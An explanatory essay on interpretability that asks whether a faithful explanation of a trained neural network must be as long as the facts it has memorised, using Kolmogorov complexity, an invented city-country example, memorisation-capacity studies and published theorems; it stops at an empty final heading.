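# Can a neural network be explained without restating everything it knows?

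## What is the difference between what a network knows and how it computes?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Its weights are the numbers that govern those steps. Each weight, in the definition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), represents the strength of a connection between nodes of the network. The output y depends on the input x and on the weights w together:

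y = f(x, w)

Programmers write f. They do not choose w. Training does that, by running the network on a great many examples and shifting the weights a little each time in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = old w − (step size) × (slope of the error at the old w)

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Mira Tolland lives in Vessin", about an invented woman and city. At first, the network gives Vessin no better odds than any other city. Those odds rise each time the network trains on the sentence, until it completes the sentence correctly. The weights now store the fact, probably spread over many of them. Saying that the network knows where Mira Tolland lives means only that its weights store this fact.

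The people who build such a system therefore understand how to build and train it far better than how it works once trained. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights that nobody can read. Interpretability research tries to close that gap. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Its mechanistic branch looks for the answer in the model's internal workings. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a practical test: someone understands a network's decision-making if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour,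 even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

Networks trained on rich data store many facts. According to one argument, any faithful explanation of such a network must include those facts, so it cannot be short. The length of an explanation depends largely on whether it covers the network's world knowledge or its mechanism, which can differ greatly in size. World knowledge is the information about the training data's subject matter stored in the weights, such as who lives where. The mechanism is the procedure by which the network turns an input and its stored knowledge into an output.

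### Measuring size in bits

The description length of a thing is the number of bits needed to write it down in some fixed language, where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice. Picking one of D equally likely options costs log2(D) bits, so N independent facts of that kind cost

N × log2(D) bits

Specifying one fact with eight possible values takes 3 bits. Specifying one city out of 100 takes about 6.64 bits. The number of bits per fact can be fractional because a good code encodes many facts together.

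Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this sort of count to measure how much language models store. They generated biographies of invented people, drawing each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random, and trained models on the text. A birth city drawn from 200 possibilities carries 7.64 bits per person. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the design, puts the total for all the random attributes at about 47.6 bits per person, excluding names. The biographies also mention the city where each person works, but this adds nothing to the total because it is always the city where the employer has its headquarters.

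After training on each fact about 1,000 times, Allen-Zhu and Li's models held about 2 bits of world knowledge per weight. After 100 times, their GPT-2 models held about 1 bit per weight. World knowledge can therefore be measured, at least when researchers invent the facts and know exactly how much there was to learn.

A plain table is not always the shortest way to write something down. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

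K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program for it and |p| is the program's length in bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which a one-line loop can print. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. For example, fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter.

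The value of K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a compiler of fixed length can translate any program from one language into another. K also can't be computed for every string by any single program. Ordinary compression software gives an upper limit, but in general nobody can be sure that no shorter program exists. This is mostly not a problem for random data, because the count above gives K approximately, with overwhelming probability.

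Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces x when the program receives another object y free of charge:

K(x | y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }

In the extreme case y is x itself, and a program that copies its input is enough, as *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) notes. A more useful example is a long list of random numbers and the same list in ascending order. Producing the sorted list from the original takes only a sorting routine, perhaps a few hundred bits, however long the list is. Recovering the original from the sorted list takes a much longer program, because sorting destroyed the original order and the program has to contain it.

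### Two networks with the same answers

A random draw assigns each of 10,000 invented people to one of 100 invented cities, and each city to one of 16 invented countries. One network, called the combining network, stores a table of each person's city and a table of each city's country. To answer which country a person lives in, it looks up the person's city in the first table, then that city's country in the second. This is a two-step question because the answer comes from two stored facts.

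The draw is random because real facts partly predict one another (a Portuguese surname is some evidence of a Portuguese city), which makes it impossible to tell how much of an answer came from memory and how much from inference. The biographies in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) avoid this problem in the same way. No fact in them follows from any other, so the experimenters can separate recall from reasoning.

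| Item | Count | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| City of each person | 10,000 × log2(100) | 66,439 |
| Country of each city | 100 × log2(16) | 400 |
| Procedure that combines the tables | assumed | 500 |
| Country of each person, as one direct table | 10,000 × log2(16) | 40,000 |

The count takes the names as given, in a numbered list. The 500 bits are an assumption, but the exact figure hardly matters, because the procedure stays about the same size as the population grows, while the table of people grows in proportion to the number of people. In the combining network, the two tables and the procedure total 67,339 bits, and the procedure makes up less than one per cent of that.

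A direct network stores each person's country in a single 40,000-bit table and doesn't store where in the country anyone lives. (A more efficient code would shorten the table by about a thousand bits, because countries with more cities have more residents.) Its procedure is also simpler, since it only has to find the person and output the country. This design needs far less storage if the only question is which country someone lives in. It loses that advantage if it must also name each person's city, because it then needs the 66,439-bit table as well.

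The two networks give the same answers to all 10,000 country questions, so no further testing with those questions can distinguish them.

We can tell the two networks apart by changing a fact stored inside them. To make the test possible, we also give the direct network the 400-bit list of cities, so that it can answer questions about cities and has a matching entry to change. If we then change Vessin's country in both networks, the combining network gives the new country for every resident of Vessin, about 100 people on average, including Mira Tolland. The direct network changes only its answer about Vessin, because it looks up a person's country without using their city. To get the same effect there, an editor would have to rewrite each resident's entry.

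*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a close variant of this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". The researchers found internal activity that represented Texas between the activity for Dallas and the activity for Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with California activity from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This changed an intermediate result during a single run and left the stored facts alone. The logic is the same, though, because a model that went straight from Dallas to Austin would have had no Texas step to replace.

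In the same experiment, Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the division between the two invented networks is a little too neat. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, also saw both designs in one model. They gave Llama 3 (3B), a small open model from Meta, a range of two-step tasks and decoded its internal states layer by layer. When the task was to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared as an intermediate step. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the model could produce the right year with no sign of the director at any point. Most examples clearly fitted one design, with 82 per cent scoring either very low or high on their measure of an intermediate step. The director may still have been represented, because their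 decoding methods recover only some of what a model represents. Still, the combining network and the direct network both seem to be fair sketches of what happens in trained models, sometimes in the same one.

### Answers, facts and procedure

Someone who asks for an explanation of the combining network may want an account of its answers, its stored facts, or its procedure.

The answers are the 10,000 pairs of person and country. Both networks give the same answers, so a description of the answers alone applies equally to both. The answers also don't determine the facts behind them. If Mira Tolland's country has six cities, the complete list of answers doesn't narrow down which one is hers.

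Knowing which facts a network holds does not tell us how it will answer either, because it can hold every fact it needs and fail to combine them. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) on two-step questions, which they answered without writing out any reasoning. The models knew each single fact, yet got only 37 to 64 per cent of the questions right from memory. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names, they got at least 94 per cent right, even with three steps. So the models could combine facts, but often failed when they had to recall those facts from memory. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tracked this ability during training. They built a network that feeds the result of the first step into a second pass, and trained it to predict every word of an artificial text. Its accuracy on new two-step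 questions rose and then declined. The decline arose in the second step while the network still recalled both facts, so a complete list of what it knew would not have shown the change.

The Vessin test detects the procedure. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's own at each stage. A list of 10,000 countries is behaviourally faithful to both networks, but only an account that includes the city as an intermediate step is explanatorily faithful to the combining network.

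Meeting that stricter standard can make an explanation longer than a list of the network's outputs. The intermediate step for Mira Tolland is the city Vessin, so an explanation that matches the network's steps for all 10,000 people must produce each person's city. If the explanation has to contain the cities itself, they alone take 66,439 bits, compared with 40,000 for a list of the answers.

Conditional complexity gives the opposite impression. Given both tables, a 500-bit procedure that finds a person's city and then that city's country is enough to produce the whole list of answers. This short description seems to explain how the network computes, and it includes no one's address. But we can't use it to predict anything about Mira Tolland without knowing where she lives. Can anyone explain the procedure without also giving the facts?

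## Why might an explanation have to be as long as what the network has learned?

The 500-bit procedure is useless for prediction without the tables. A more general version of this difficulty leads some researchers to doubt that anyone can understand a network trained on rich data. The argument has five steps:

1. A network that performs well at a rich task contains a lot of information about the world.
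2. Much of that information is incompressible, meaning that no description of it is much shorter than the information itself.
3. A faithful explanation of the network lets whoever has it reproduce the network's performance.
4. A faithful explanation therefore contains the information as well, and is about as long.
5. Nobody can understand an explanation of that length.

The third step requires a stand-alone explanation, one that reproduces the behaviour without access to the model, its data or any other store of facts. For the two invented networks, anyone who can derive all 10,000 countries from such an explanation can also write out the whole random list, which takes about 39,000 bits even in an efficient code. The explanation therefore can't be much shorter than that, however well it's worded.

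### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording made the main argument for this in 2019, partly by comparing two board games. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, but a player who follows three rules, ranked by importance, never loses. Nobody knows how many rules unbeatable play at Go would take. Lillicrap and Kording expect the list to have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information about how to play better. Go players have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, but Lillicrap and Kording think these attempts have mostly failed.

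Two hypothetical lists of a million rules show why the tail matters. If each rule adds half as much skill as the one before, the first ten supply 99.9 per cent of the total and an author can drop the rest. If the tenth rule adds a tenth as much as the first, the hundredth a hundredth as much, and so on, the first ten supply only 20 per cent and the first thousand 52 per cent, so a short list would describe a weak player. The invented population is more extreme because every address is worth the same, so half the table gives roughly half the answers.

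Lillicrap and Kording also point to the number of possible Go games. Even a cautious count, with 800 moves and 100 options for each, gives 10^1600 games, so a piece of knowledge that rules out half of them achieves almost nothing. But the number of games doesn't determine the number of rules. Nim, in which players take counters from heaps, has a one-line winning strategy however large the heaps are. In principle, a short program could play Go perfectly by searching every continuation to the end and choosing the best, though it would never finish in practice. Perfect Go play therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, but it seems to lack a short description that also runs in reasonable time.

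Balloons are a better example of incompressible knowledge. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. These facts can't be computed from a few principles, and Lillicrap and Kording think it unlikely that anyone is born with them. They estimate that people know roughly 30,000 object categories, and suggest that a person knows more than a few bytes about each, possibly megabytes. The total therefore varies widely, from 3 megabytes at a hundred bytes per category to 30 gigabytes at a megabyte per category.

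They conclude that most of the information in a working model comes from the world and arguably cannot be compressed. They expect simple models to work where the world is simple, as with the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves.

Lillicrap and Kording respond to the idea that a shorter explanation could be roughly right by arguing that more compressed systems tend to perform poorly in complex domains. Part of their evidence comes from distillation, in which engineers train a small network to imitate a larger one. Engineers could not readily shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs to classify, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't interpret the shrunken networks either. This evidence shows how far engineers had got by 2019, but it doesn't rule out a much shorter description, since no general method can find the shortest one.

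Physicists can't list the state of every atom in a gas, but they can use temperature and pressure to predict what the gas as a whole will do. By analogy, some neuroscientists expect to find a compact middle-level description of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a rough description might help to predict something like eye movements, but they reject the idea for harder tasks. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and past events affect them only briefly, while each brain cell may be unique and may still be affected by events as far back as the animal's birth. The entries in the invented city table aren't interchangeable either, since swapping two people's cities will usually make the network give two wrong answers.

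The analogy with gases fits the lookup procedure better than the facts, though. The combining network looks up all 10,000 people in the same way, so one description of the lookup covers everyone. Lillicrap and Kording's objection doesn't rule out a compact account of how a network uses what it has learned.

Lillicrap and Kording are also less certain than the argument may suggest. They allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, which programmers could use to write a strong Go player or image recogniser without training a network. This is a severe test, because the programmers would still have to type in everything about balloons. Lillicrap and Kording say compactness is necessary for understanding "at least so far", and they mention that machines more capable than people might understand what people can't. In the meantime, they recommend studying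 how networks learn.

### Other versions of the argument

Sutton (2019) reached a related conclusion four months earlier in *The Bitter Lesson*, based on the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This helped at first, but general methods that used more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually worked better each time. Sutton's explanation is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because they reflect an outside world that is just as complex. He wants designers to build in methods that can discover this complexity and to stop looking for simple ways to think about it.

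His history is about what people can build into a system beforehand. Someone who fails to write down the knowledge needed for a good speech recogniser may still be able to read some of it out of a network that has learned it.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, uses much the same history in a proof by contradiction. If a set of human-readable rules fully described a large language model, it would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. Expert systems are weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist. But history shows only that the rule sets people wrote by hand were weaker. A complete set for a language model might contain billions of rules, far more than interviews ever produced.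 The proof therefore supports, at most, the claim that the set of rules would be very long.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott compare the size of a model with the size of the explanation researchers want. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while the explanation should ideally fit in a person's short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could distil the model's behaviour into a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If someone could, engineers could probably have made the model itself far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who made a similar point in 2018. He argued that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians in images, people would have solved that problem long ago.

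They also raise a safety concern. A compressed account loses the rare cases, and these are often where the risks lie.

A terabyte is a billion times larger than a kilobyte, but the kilobyte is an odd limit to choose, because people understand textbooks, which can run to a megabyte of text. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves propose studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. Lillicrap and Kording reject a very similar analogy for complicated tasks. A high-level description would presumably lose rare cases too, so it avoids the objection only if people use it to steer a model and don't treat it as a full explanation.

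The replies barely address length. In *SAE vs. RepE*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader of the article defends one of the research methods it criticises, and the commenters discuss that method's technical problems and some alternatives. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the general claim that as systems become more complex, explanations of them become too complex to be useful. He answers that people designed neural networks, which are closed and deterministic, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't make the explanation any shorter, because Lillicrap and Kording also assume full access to every weight and still know of no compact description.

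### How much does a network store?

Allen-Zhu and Li measured the facts that models could recall from invented biographies and found 2 bits per weight. The figure held for several network designs and after rounding each weight to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used material with no facts in it at all. They trained networks of 100,000 to 20 million weights on sequences of 64 symbols, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One sequence contains 64 × log2(2,048) = 704 bits. A network that predicts the symbols well allows a shorter code for the sequence, so the saving measures how much of it the network has stored:

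stored bits = 704 − (length of the code for the sequence, given the network)

Morris and colleagues added up the savings over each data set. Networks with enough capacity memorised small sets completely, but with larger sets the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. When the researchers used 32 bits for each weight instead of 16, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Doubling the file size thus raised capacity by 9 per cent, so file size is a poor guide to how much a model knows.

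The result depends on the set-up and the counting rule. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with random labels and found 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight, depending on how the researchers fitted the line. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers train on top of an existing model. In some runs on the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, training shortened the code for unseen random sequences from 1,068 to about 840 bits, but the measured storage was zero because the method counts only reductions below 704 bits. The adapter had learned the overall statistics of the random symbols without memorising any one sequence well enough to count. This is one reason the capacities in that study are lower limits.

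At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights holds 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. The sentence "Mira Tolland lives in Vessin" conveys 6.64 bits in five words. At that rate, it would take about 2.1 billion sentences, or 10.5 billion words, to write out the model's contents. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need 80 years to read them. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li put English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words in early 2024 and the non-overlapping content of English textbooks at under 16 billion. They believe that together these contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

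Capacity isn't the same as useful knowledge, though, because a useless random string can fill a network as well as a fact does. The measurements also come from training designed to fill the network, while ordinary training text repeats many facts only rarely and surrounds them with material of little value. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, and showed each useful fact 100 times, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

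Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised particular passages until they neared capacity. With more data, the models stored less about individual passages and began to learn general patterns, which helped them predict text that wasn't in their training data.

More importantly, the argument has to establish the minimum information that a given performance requires, and capacity is only the maximum a network can hold. A model that only answers the country questions needs about 39,000 bits for them, even if its weights could hold 14 billion.

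*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) comes closer to measuring such a minimum. Li, of the company Pine AI, assembled 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. If there are about 500 plausible years, storing the answer takes about 9 bits, and reasoning can't reduce that. By one estimate, the general ability that fits into each weight doubles roughly every 3.5 months. If obscure facts compressed at the same pace, newer models would recall many more of them than older models of the same size. Li calculated that accuracy would then rise by 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, it rose by only 0.13 points a month after Li allowed for size, and that rise may have been chance.

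This is good evidence that some facts are hard to compress, more so than skills. But Li chose the questions for that property and threw out any that a rule could answer, so the result can't show how much of what a model has learned consists of such facts.

### Which premises can someone deny?

A network almost certainly needs information about the world to answer questions about particular people and places. Much of this information also seems incompressible when it consists of facts such as addresses and founding years. The case for incompressibility is weaker for skills such as reasoning and parsing, which newer models fit into fewer weights. But these skills can still take billions of weights, and none of these measurements shows how much of a large model is devoted to facts and how much to skills.

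The claim that an explanation must reproduce the whole performance is more open to dispute. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, is about networks as models of the brain, but its point that a single model rarely explains anything completely applies here too. A person's habit of eating ultra-processed food, for example, helps to explain their weight, although nobody could calculate the weight from it. Knowledge of a network's mechanisms can likewise pass the practical test from Sharkey and colleagues without being complete, if it helps someone to control the network. Barez and colleagues list complete mechanistic understanding as one of six orientations in the field, alongside a pragmatic one that aims at particular safety tasks.

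Potts gives an example of what partial understanding can achieve. Researchers studied how language models keep track of word order, found the limits of the existing scheme, and developed new schemes that helped later models handle much longer texts. They did this without a full account of any model. But as Hendrycks and Hiscott describe, a partial explanation may leave out the rare case that matters most.

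The last premise implies that nobody can understand a long explanation. Written out as sentences, the addresses of the 10,000 invented people take 50,000 words, or three hours and twenty minutes of reading, but each sentence is easy to understand. Hardly anyone could remember them all, but a reader who can look them up doesn't need to.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses why people want a shorter explanation. It defines understanding as having a mental model of how the parts of a subject are related, which lets a person make predictions. Such models are short partly because memory is limited, and partly because people have to demonstrate their understanding to others and pass it on. Brevity isn't enough by itself. Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws. Copying the records in shorthand would also have shortened them, but the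 copyist would have understood the planets no better. By this standard, nobody would understand a network by reading gigabytes of facts about it. Someone might still understand how its parts are related and look up the facts when they need them to make a prediction.

Looking things up also avoids the step from reproducing the performance to containing the information, because that step assumes that the explanation is the only source of facts. Someone could explain the combining network by giving a listener the 500-bit procedure together with a population register, the training text or the network itself, and the listener could then reproduce every answer. A critic might object that the register supplies most of the information. If nothing outside the explanation may supply any facts, the step becomes a claim comparing two lengths, which mathematicians can try to prove.

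## What has been proved about the length of a faithful explanation?

The two lengths are easiest to compare when the explanation has to match the network perfectly. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a model as a function f, and an explanation as a second function g that imitates f and that people can understand. Understanding is hard to formalize, so the paper uses Kolmogorov complexity instead. An explanation is simple enough if some program of at most k bits computes it, where k is however much a person can take in.

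Rao then proves that any explanation clearly simpler than the model gives a different output for at least one input. Suppose K(g) is smaller than K(f), but g and f agree on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, which is impossible because K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. A perfect explanation therefore takes at least K(f) bits. That many is also enough, since the shortest program for f is a perfect explanation by this definition, even if nobody could read it.

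The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of K, and it settles less than it may seem to. A single wrong answer among billions is enough to satisfy it. It also gives no figure for K(f), which can be far smaller than the file of weights. And it applies to everything the network does, including behaviour that nobody would call knowledge. If someone types "Mira Tollund" by mistake, the combining network may still give some answer, and a perfect explanation has to reproduce that answer and those to every other misspelling.

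Rao states the result for both worst-case and average error, but the average-error version holds only if every input has some chance of coming up. For example, if nobody ever misspells a name, an explanation can get all the misspellings wrong and still have an average error of zero.

### Explaining one answer at a time

Many explanations are local, meaning that they cover only one answer or the answers to similar inputs. Rao compares them with global explanations, which cover all inputs, for functions whose output changes gradually. Suppose the output moves by at most L when the input moves by one unit, and an error of δ is acceptable. We can divide the space of inputs into small cells, about δ/L across, and write down one output for each. With d input variables, this takes roughly

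(L/δ)^d

values. If L/δ is 10, three variables need about a thousand values and twenty need about 10^20. Some functions need far fewer. A function with a constant output needs only one value, however many variables it has, so Rao's matching lower limit can't hold for every gradually changing function, as he states it.

Rao has shown that local explanations of small regions can be very short, but he has not shown this for large regions. Within δ/L of a starting point, the output can't change by more than δ, so an explanation needs only one value. For a larger region of radius r, Rao claims that the length grows only as the logarithm of Lr/δ. His proof cuts the region into small pieces with one value each, but leaves those values out of the length, reasoning that a program can find the right piece and return its value. Unless the program can consult the model, it has to contain the values or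 a way of calculating them, and in general nothing guarantees that a short way exists.

In the combining network, a local explanation of Mira Tolland's country takes 6.64 bits for her city and 4 bits for the city's country. It is short because it leaves out the other 9,999 people.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit on local explanations that also depends on how well the AI performs. Their AI gives each possible answer a probability. They measure its performance by log-perplexity, which is the number of bits of surprise at the correct answer:

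log-perplexity = −log2(probability that the AI gives to the correct answer)

An AI that is certain of the correct answer scores 0, one that gives it a probability of one half scores 1, and one that guesses blindly among 100 cities scores 6.64. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the AI's probability for every answer to any desired precision. A serial number that identifies the model doesn't qualify, because nobody can calculate those probabilities from it.

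For a question x with the correct answer y, their theorem is

log-perplexity + length + 2 log2(length + 1) ≥ K(y | x) − c

where the length is that of the explanation in bits, and c is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the AI, the question or the answer. (They use a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that differs from K by a logarithmic amount at most.) The same inequality holds for averages over many questions.

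The proof turns the explanation into a program that prints the answer. Each possible answer is given a segment of the line from 0 to 1, as long as the answer's probability. Any point inside a segment identifies its answer, and longer segments need fewer binary digits to specify such a point. The number of digits is about the log-perplexity, plus a small constant. A fixed decoding routine uses the explanation to calculate where every segment lies, then reads the digits and prints the answer. The explanation, the digits and the routine therefore make up a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than K(y | x). The logarithmic term accounts for marking where the explanation ends and the digits begin.

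So if the correct answer is complex and the AI performs well, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. In a talk about the paper, Suzuki and Wang show that the problem becomes easy when one of these conditions doesn't hold. A chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI" has a short and perfectly faithful explanation, and so does one that only repeats what the user types. The code and weights of a good chatbot are also a faithful explanation, but nobody can read them.

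The theorem requires a long explanation only if the correct answer is fixed and hard to compute. Suppose a user asks for 1,000 random coin tosses. A typical result has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the best possible AI also has a log-perplexity of 1,000 bits, so its explanation can be as short as "every toss is fair". If the user instead asks for the text of a particular novel, only one output is correct. An AI that reliably produces it has a log-perplexity near zero, and its explanation has to contain the novel in some form.

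Suzuki and Wang use Kolmogorov complexity rather than entropy (the average unpredictability of the answers) because an AI's average log-perplexity can never be lower than the entropy. An inequality with entropy on the right would therefore hold whatever the length of the explanation.

### All 10,000 questions at once

For a single question about the invented population, the theorem sets almost no minimum length for an explanation. Mira Tolland lives in one of 100 cities, so a program can store the answer in 7 bits. In general, K(y | x) can't exceed the length of the answer by more than a constant. The constant c covers several fixed routines and is probably far more than 7 bits, in which case even an explanation of length zero satisfies the inequality. Averaging over the population doesn't strengthen the bound, because the average of 10,000 small numbers is still small.

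Suzuki and Wang extend their result to global explanations by pointing out that a global explanation must be at least as long as any local one, up to a constant. The longest local explanation sets this bound, but the argument about world knowledge needs a bound closer to the sum of them all. If a chatbot never writes more than 500 words, or about 3,000 characters, then at 7 bits per character no answer has a complexity much above 21,000 bits. Applied to single answers, the theorem therefore can't show that a global explanation must be much longer than 21,000 bits, even if the chatbot stores 14 billion bits of facts.

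We can get a much stronger result by treating all the questions as one. Let x be a request for the city of every person on the numbered list, and let y be the complete table. There are

100^10,000 = 2^66,439

possible tables. Short programs are scarce, so fewer than one table in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than 66,439 bits. For almost every table that a random draw produces, K(y | x) is therefore within 20 bits of 66,439 or above it.

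An explanation that covers each person separately also gives the complete table, because a short loop can apply it to everyone on the list. If the network gets every address right, almost every draw therefore requires an explanation of about 66,400 bits, less a constant. That is about 9,500 characters of plain text in a notation that wastes nothing. For the invented network, it is a theorem that an explanation that reproduces the answers must contain the information, at least for stand-alone explanations.

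The stronger version also handles networks that haven't learned everything. Over a list of separate questions, the log-perplexities add up:

total log-perplexity + length of explanation ≥ about 66,400 − c

A network that gives each correct city a probability of 90 per cent has a total log-perplexity of about 1,520 bits, so a faithful explanation still needs about 64,900 bits. If the network has learned nothing, its total log-perplexity is 66,439 bits, and one line saying that every city is equally likely is enough to explain it. If it has learned the cities of half the people and nothing about the rest, the explanation needs about half the bits required for the full table. In each case, the explanation has to contain roughly as much information as the network has learned about the table.

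Suzuki and Wang also show how to cover the network's internal workings by adding its internal states to the output and applying the same theorem. For the combining network, a stand-alone explanation that matches the network's steps has to include each person's city, so the minimum length rises from about the length of the country list to at least the length of the city table.

Whether 66,439 bits are too many for a person is a separate question. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as a necessary condition for understanding, and cite the world record for memorising the digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. The city table has 20,000 digits, two per person, so the record holder could presumably have learned it. But 14 billion bits are about 60,000 times the record.

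### How much does it help to allow mistakes?

People may not need a perfect explanation. Suppose an explanation of the city table is allowed to give the wrong city for 10 per cent of the people. The simplest way to shorten it is to leave out the last 1,010 people and guess Vessin for all of them. About ten of these guesses will be right and about 1,000 wrong, and the explanation will be 10 per cent shorter.

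A more efficient code does better. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with approximate copies, gives the smallest number of bits per person that allows a share D of wrong answers:

R(D) = log2(100) − H(D) − D × log2(99)

H(D) = −D × log2(D) − (1 − D) × log2(1 − D)

For D = 0.1, this gives 6.64 − 0.47 − 0.66 = 5.51 bits per person. The whole table then takes about 55,100 bits, a saving of 17 per cent.

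Counting gives the same figure. To specify a true table that differs from a given approximate table for 1,000 people, we have to state which 1,000 people the approximate table gets wrong, which takes about 4,690 bits, and which of the 99 other cities each of them lives in, which takes another 6,629. One approximate table is therefore accurate enough for about 2^11,319 true tables. Since there are 2^66,439 true tables, covering them all takes at least 2^55,120 approximate ones. There are too few explanations much shorter than 55,120 bits to cover more than a tiny fraction of the true tables.

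| Wrong answers allowed | Bits per person | Whole table | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.64 | 66,439 | none |
| 1% | 6.50 | 64,968 | 2% |
| 10% | 5.51 | 55,120 | 17% |
| 25% | 4.18 | 41,752 | 37% |
| 50% | 2.33 | 23,292 | 65% |

For a random table, an explanation that gets half the addresses wrong still needs more than a third of the bits, so tolerating a moderate number of errors doesn't make a short explanation possible.

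Rao connects explanation length with rate-distortion theory in general terms, and offers a theorem about random functions that answer only yes or no. According to the theorem, an explanation almost as long as the full list of answers will still be wrong at least a quarter of the time. This can't be right, because an explanation can list the first three quarters of the answers and give the more common answer for all the rest. It is then wrong on at most half of the last quarter, or an eighth of the list. Rao's method of proof works only for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the length of the list, and rate-distortion theory puts the true limit at about 19 per cent.

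Tolerating some error can shorten an explanation much more where the behaviour has some structure. *Provably efficient succinct and precise explanations* studies certificates, which are sets of input features that fix a model's output whatever the other features are, and notes that exact certificates are generally much longer than those that allow a small error. Suppose a light turns on when a main switch and at least 35 of 100 other switches are on. If the others are set at random, knowing that the main switch is on is enough to predict the light correctly about 99.9 per cent of the time, but an exact certificate that the light is on has to list the main switch and 35 others.

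*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), a survey, reports that in some domains exact explanations of this kind are far too large for a human decision-maker to understand, even though each covers a single prediction. Researchers have therefore developed versions that hold with high probability. The device has a regularity that one switch nearly captures, whereas the random table has none.

The saving also depends on how often each question comes up. The 17 per cent figure assumes that people ask about everyone equally often. If 90 per cent of the questions concern the same 1,000 people, an explanation that lists only their cities gets at least 90 per cent of the answers right and takes about 6,640 bits, a tenth of the full table. Real questions are probably uneven in this way, so a short explanation could do well on average, but it would leave out the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

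Suzuki and Wang prove a more extreme version of the same point. They construct an environment whose exact probabilities take an arbitrarily long program to describe, but in which an AI with a short explanation performs almost perfectly. They start with simple probabilities and move a tiny amount from one outcome to another that is very hard to specify. An exact description has to identify that outcome, but an AI that ignores the change loses almost nothing. A complicated world therefore doesn't require a long explanation if the complications hardly ever affect the answers. Their theorem avoids this problem because it uses the average complexity of the correct answers, which a very rare complication barely raises.

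They leave the general question of incomplete faithfulness to future work. The calculations for the city table answer it only for an unusually simple case, in which the facts are independent and all mistakes are equally serious.

### What a short explanation can leave out of the count

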